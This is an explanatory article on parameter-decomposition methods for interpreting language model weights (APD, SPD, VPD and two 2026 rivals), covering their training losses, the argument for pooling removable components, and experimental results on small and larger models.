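If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs only one piece at a time, while the second always needs both. If the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second split needs only one piece and the first needs both. The better split therefore depends on the inputs the network processes, so we can't find it from the weights alone. Data determines the components during training, and they stay fixed afterward.

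Dan Braun and colleagues proposed the first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in 2025. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much every component contributes, keeps the top *k*, and trains their sum to reproduce the model's output. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey identified several problems with APD. Each component is as large as the whole network, so the method uses far too much memory. Users have to choose *k* in advance, and APD finds the right mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings. Gradients also often give an inaccurate estimate of what happens when a component is removed.

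Bushnaq and colleagues' own method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. For an MLP matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, each subcomponent takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers to describe, compared with about 2.4 million for a full matrix. SPD also replaces gradients with a direct test that removes random amounts of the supposedly unneeded pieces and checks whether the output changes. In toy models with known mechanisms, SPD recovered those mechanisms, including in two models where APD had failed.

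### How VPD decides what an input needs

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extended SPD to a complete language model in April 2026. The new method is called VPD, for "adVersarial Parameter Decomposition". It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where v_c is the direction that subcomponent *c* reads, u_c is the direction it writes, and Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can represent mechanisms in superposition.

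A separate network, the causal importance function, then gives every subcomponent a number *g* between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that it should be possible to remove any amount of it. The remainder always gets 0. To check these values, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) r

where *r* is between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, the mask is 1 whatever *r* is. If *g* is 0, the mask equals *r*, so the subcomponent may be fully present, absent or anything in between. The model runs with the masked weights, and training penalises any divergence from its original output.

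In SPD, *r* is random, but random removals rarely include the most harmful ones. The researchers found that SPD-style training could leave combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal made the output worse than random guessing. VPD therefore also uses an optimiser to search for the values of *r* that harm the output most. Training alternates between this search and improving the decomposition.

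This requirement is strict. Two subcomponents may cancel each other out, like the pair of sources in Arora and colleagues' objection. VPD has to count both as needed, because removing only one would change the model's output, even though removing both would not.

The full training loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when *r* is random | Unneeded pieces are removable in typical combinations |
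| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when *r* is as harmful as the optimiser can make it | They are removable in bad combinations too |
| Importance minimality | Σ gᵖ, over all subcomponents and tokens | Few pieces count as needed |
| Frequency minimality | Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + n), where n is the subcomponent's total gᵖ over the batch | Pieces with several jobs split up |
| Remainder penalty | The squared entries of Δ | The subcomponents themselves add up to the weights |

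The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so that the penalty comes closer to counting the needed pieces.

The frequency term encourages splitting subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs, for instance one when their input is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. Suppose such a subcomponent is needed on eight tokens, four for each job. The importance term is 8 whether or not the subcomponent is split in two, but splitting reduces the frequency term from 8 × log₂ 9 = 25.4 to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 = 18.6, which lowers the loss. The researchers aren't confident that this is the best measure of simplicity.

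### A model with 67 million parameters

The team trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile and decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding or unembedding. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 remained in use, and an average token needed 205 of them.

How well these pieces reproduce the model depends on which ones are active. The last column shows the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss.

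| Subcomponents used, without the remainder | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| (Original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents nearly add up to the model. But an explanation that includes only the 205 needed ones corresponds to the fourth row, where loss increases by 0.23 nats. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a model with that loss has had only about an eighth of the original's training.

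The researchers compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. For a given number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders, however they counted the units. But the comparison was not quite fair, because VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to imitate each layer. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer had an advantage.

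The transcoders had a different weakness in that they did well only under the conditions they were trained in. The table shows how much the loss rose with per-layer transcoders when each one received the original model's activations and when it received activations that already contained errors from earlier replacements.

| | Tested on original activations | Tested with accumulated errors |
|---|---|---|
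| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with accumulated errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A transcoder that imitated its MLP faithfully would do about equally well in both columns. These transcoders had evidently learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors. VPD is not the most accurate in either column, but its stability across the two is better evidence that it describes what the MLPs do.

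It also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the team made eight times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), while transcoders used nearly all their extra features.

Subcomponents matched poorly between training runs with different random starts. The average cosine similarity between a subcomponent's direction and its closest match in another run was 0.48 for the directions written and 0.52 for those read. For whole subcomponents it was 0.28. Per-layer transcoders with their usual training scored 0.81. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, what is said about one subcomponent depends partly on the run that produced it, even though the subcomponents in every run add up to the same weights.

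### Attention behaviour across several heads

The same method applies to attention, where transcoders have been hard to use. The query, key, value and output matrices of a layer each cover all its heads, so one subcomponent can act in several heads at once. Writing the query and key matrices as sums of subcomponents turns a head's attention score into a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_c Σ_k (v_c · x_q) (u_cᵀ R_τ u_k) (v_k · x_k)

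Here *c* indexes the query subcomponents and *k* indexes the key subcomponents. The vectors x_q and x_k are the normalised vectors at the two tokens, and R_τ is the rotation for the distance τ between those tokens. The vectors u_c and u_k are the parts that belong to the given head.

The middle factor stays the same on every text. The researchers' static measure of interaction is based on this factor, adjusted for the lengths of v_c and v_k. Its sign depends on whether each subcomponent's activation is usually positive or negative where it is needed, so the measure doesn't come from the weights alone. The data-dependent measure is the whole product. In an invented example, if the middle factor is 0.5 and the two tokens supply 2 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the score. If the key token supplies 0.1 instead of 3, the pair adds 0.1, although its static strength is unchanged.

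The team studied the second layer, which uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents. That makes 720 pairs for each head and distance, few enough for people to work through. A table of feature pairs for one head of Gemma 2 2B, a far larger model, has more than 250 million entries.

One pair accounts for attention to the previous token and other recent ones. Both of its subcomponents are needed on more than 96 per cent of tokens, and their static interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. One head in the layer is a typical previous-token head, but the pair shows the same pattern in other heads too. Removing the pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head where that attention had been strong, while removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference. This result is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than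 subcomponents having weights in several heads, because the method doesn't confine a subcomponent to one head.

The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Different heads use this pair to attend to earlier tokens at different distances, probably to track where the current clause or bracket began.

A third example combines the two measures. One query subcomponent is strongly active on linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only after words such as "it" or "there". Its strongest partners by the static measure are a key subcomponent for "it" and another that responds mainly to "there", so the query has nothing to match without a suitable earlier word. The researchers also used the weights to decide where to look for mistakes, and found texts in which the verb attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

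These findings concern attention scores, so they don't show how much attention a token receives, which also depends on the other tokens' scores. The researchers also suspect that their decomposition of this layer is somewhat faulty, because the subcomponents in its MLP interact with each other unusually often.

### Why removable pieces could be pooled

The main reason to insist on removal in any combination is that it would allow explanations of single inputs to be combined. The argument in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has four steps:

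1. On input x₁, the model needs only a set S₁ of components. Running S₁ alone gives about the same output as the full model.
2. Adding back any of the other components, in any combination, does not change the output on x₁.
3. The same is true of input x₂ and its set S₂.
4. The pooled set S₁ ∪ S₂ consists of S₁ and some components that x₁ doesn't need. By step 2, these do no harm, so the pooled set still gives the right output on x₁. By the same reasoning, it gives the right output on x₂.

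Researchers could then add more inputs one at a time, working up from single prompts to a whole task and eventually to everything the model does. Merged attribution graphs have no such guarantee.

Step 2 is essential because it would not be enough to require that the model still works when all the unneeded components are removed together. The paper shows this with a counterexample. Each text in the training data gets its own component, which gives the right output on that text and is counted as needed only there. One last component, never counted as needed, makes the components sum to the model's weights.

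This can be done with a model that has a single weight of 3 and multiplies its input by it. Let there be two inputs, 1 and 2:

| Component | Value | Needed on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Input 1 |
| B | 3 | Input 2 |
| Remainder | −3 | Neither |

The components add up to 3, each input needs only one of them, and removing all the others together always leaves the right answer. The decomposition meets these standards perfectly even though it is only a lookup table. The stricter test rejects it because component B was supposed to be harmless on input 1, but using A and B together gives a weight of 6, so the output is 6 instead of 3.

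### How far the argument holds in practice

The conclusion holds if the premises are true, but step 2 is only partly true for the 67-million-parameter model. To test step 2, the team used an optimiser to search for harmful removals among the pieces marked as unneeded, and measured how far the output diverged from the original.

| Steps of search | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
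| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would diverge by at most ln 50,277, or 10.8 nats. After 160 steps, removing supposedly unneeded pieces therefore makes the model much worse than uniform guessing. The search was also fairly restricted, because it had to find a single set of removals for all 128 texts in a batch.

Requiring perfect robustness would rule out good decompositions, because in a network with superposition, circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 unused pieces each contribute 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their sum is typically about 1. An optimiser that removes all the negative ones leaves about 5,000 × 0.01 = 50, which could easily change the output, although no single piece does anything useful. The team therefore made the optimiser use the same removals for many texts, so that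 it would find systematic faults and not merely noise.

The researchers don't know how much robustness pooling requires. They suggest, as a practical standard, that the decomposition should withstand the removals people will actually want to make. Pooling removes every component that none of the pooled inputs needs, and these sets of removed components are much less adversarial than the ones an optimiser finds. The paper doesn't report a direct test of such removals, which could be done by pooling the components for many texts and measuring the loss as the pool grows.

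Its two case studies show that the results depend heavily on the kind of removal. For "The princess lost her crown", the team searched for the subcomponents that the model needs to predict "her". When the search only required the output to be preserved after removing all the others together, six subcomponents were enough, and they gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the full model. But removing only some of the others, chosen to cause harm, cut the probability to less than 0.0005. When the search included such harmful removals, it kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under those removals was 0.443.

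The six components form two recognisable paths. One carries forward the information that "princess" is female, and the other uses the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. The six also predict "her" after "The lady lost", but they leave out the parts of the model that suppress other answers.

In the second case study, the model has to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". Removing the second layer's attention output at "v" lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model relies on that output. But when everything outside the pruned graph is switched off, the same removal leaves the probability near 1. Many methods for finding circuits also test them with everything else switched off, so they could miss an essential part too.

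The team repeated the pronoun study with "prince" and "his". That graph has 160 subcomponents, of which 95 also appear at the same token in the graph for "princess". Pooling the two graphs would give 215, so adding one nearly identical sentence makes the explanation more than 40 per cent larger. It is hard to say where the growth would level off, but the upper limit is the whole model, which has about 10,000 subcomponents at every token.

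### What pooling would leave unexplained

Even if pooling works perfectly, it guarantees only that the pooled components give the right outputs, and it doesn't show how they interact. The graphs in the case studies use gradients to measure how strongly one subcomponent affects another, so their edges hold for one prompt, as in other attribution graphs. The researchers acknowledge that such a graph can't reproduce the model's computation, because it lacks the functions that connect its nodes.

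Some of those functions are simple. Apart from normalisation, the inputs to query, key, value and first MLP matrices are sums of what earlier subcomponents wrote. The neurons and attention are harder. As a first check on neurons, the team measured how often two subcomponents strongly affect the same neurons at the same token. Most pairs hardly did, and many of the exceptions involved a small group of very active subcomponents. The measure is crude, but the result gives some hope that the MLPs can be described in manageable blocks.

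Interference is likely to return as well. With about 10,000 subcomponents in 768 dimensions, most of the virtual weights between them can't be zero, so a table of these weights should again contain useless connections. The team saw a related effect in activations: subcomponents often respond to inputs where they aren't needed.

The importance values also depend on the input. The network that computes them reads all the model's activations, including those at later tokens, which the model itself can't use. Based on the dimensions in the paper, this network has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The subcomponents are the same on every input, but a rule for when each one matters exists only inside this larger network, so an analyst has to infer the rule from examples, as with the linking verbs.

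Editing the weights tests a general claim more directly. The researchers found a subcomponent that the model needs at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed the direction it writes so that it promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, with limited effects elsewhere. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did better on both counts. Compared with the edit, fine-tuning on only 10 examples had smaller side effects near emoticons but larger ones in other text. The researchers chose this case because the relevant subcomponents were unusually specialised, so the result shows that such edits are possible but not that they usually work.

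### Two rivals that give up part of the test

Two methods from later in 2026 split the weights of much larger models, but unlike VPD, neither requires that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination.

| | VPD | Sparse weight decomposition | Activation-supported decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the pieces add up to the weights? | Yes, with a small remainder | Approximately | Not required |
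| What decides which pieces are active? | A learned importance function | Nothing: all pieces are always active | Features of the model's activations |
| Removals during training | Any combination of unneeded pieces | None | All inactive pieces together |
| Largest model, one matrix | – | 27 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Largest model, all attention and MLP matrices | 67 million parameters | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Small |

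*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) approximates each matrix W by a product AB of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero. Every unit between A and B is again a rank-one piece, but it reads from only a few entries of the input and writes to only a few entries of the output. The pieces are the same for every input, and the method doesn't need to train an importance function.

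The method can work without data by minimising the difference between W and AB, but Yan and colleagues more often minimise the error on a sample of real activations. When both versions had 75 per cent fewer nonzero entries than the original, the one fitted without data came closer to the weights (a relative error of 0.366, against 0.415), but the one fitted with data came closer to the model's behaviour.

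This method needed only a few thousand tokens to reach a low error on one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, while transcoders needed about a million. At equal loss, its circuits for four standard tasks also had fewer connections than circuits made of transcoder features or VPD subcomponents. Counting connections favours this method, since the units in the other two connect to almost every entry of the residual stream. Exact but dense factorisations of the same matrix also needed more connections, so the advantage comes from the zeros in the factors rather than from factorising. Fewer connections may not make a circuit easier to understand, because the individual entries of the residual stream have no meaning of their own.

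With all of GPT-2 Small's attention and MLP matrices replaced, the errors accumulated and the loss reached 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero entries on more text brought it down to 3.44, about the same as a model trained with sparse weights from the start. But the adjusted pieces are no longer simply a factorisation of GPT-2's weights.

The sparse units are general, but each circuit is specific to one task, because Yan and colleagues rank the units by their effect on that task. They test a circuit by fixing all the other units at their average values. This removes the other units in only one combination, and the lookup table would pass such a test. They also warn against treating the units as independent, because units that feed the same neurons often interact.

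Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, published in September, start from the fact that weights alone don't determine a split. Their method trains a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations together with the weight pieces and ties each piece to one feature. Piece *c* is active exactly when feature *c* is:

output = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c, where g_c is 1 if feature c is active and 0 otherwise

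Training requires this sum to match the original matrix's output, and requires the features to reconstruct the activations. The method is easier to train in deep networks because it measures the error at the matrix itself rather than at the end of the model.

Cao and colleagues found a large difference from VPD when they decomposed single matrices in bigger models. They asked a language model to pick out which of five texts didn't belong with a component, a task where guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time.

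| Matrix from | Activation-supported | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57% | 22% |

VPD is sensitive to its settings, and its developers might have tuned it better. But Yan and colleagues also had trouble with it. In their experiments on single matrices, the original version was never as accurate as the other methods, so they used a modified version to compare circuits. So far, there is good evidence that VPD works on a small model, but little evidence that it works on a large one.

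Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that pieces add up to the weights and withstand separate removal, because including them gave mixed or worse results. The pooling argument therefore no longer applies to their method. Training only switches off all the inactive pieces together, and the lookup table passes that test. A fixed number of features can't memorise billions of tokens one by one, but several narrow pieces could still stand in for one general mechanism. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their method, so the method raises the same question as a transcoder about whether its fixed vectors describe the model or a substitute.

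They then decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 pieces and looked for the known circuit that completes a sentence with the right name. In an induction head, they found a query piece for names and a key piece for tokens that follow names. Removing the pair from the weights suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. The pair is less specific than the mechanism, because the key piece responds to a token after any name, not only the name in question.

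The connection strength between two pieces in different layers is the dot product of the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads, multiplied by the first piece's average contribution on tokens where the second is active. This measure has the same form as expected residual attribution, so it also misses inhibition.
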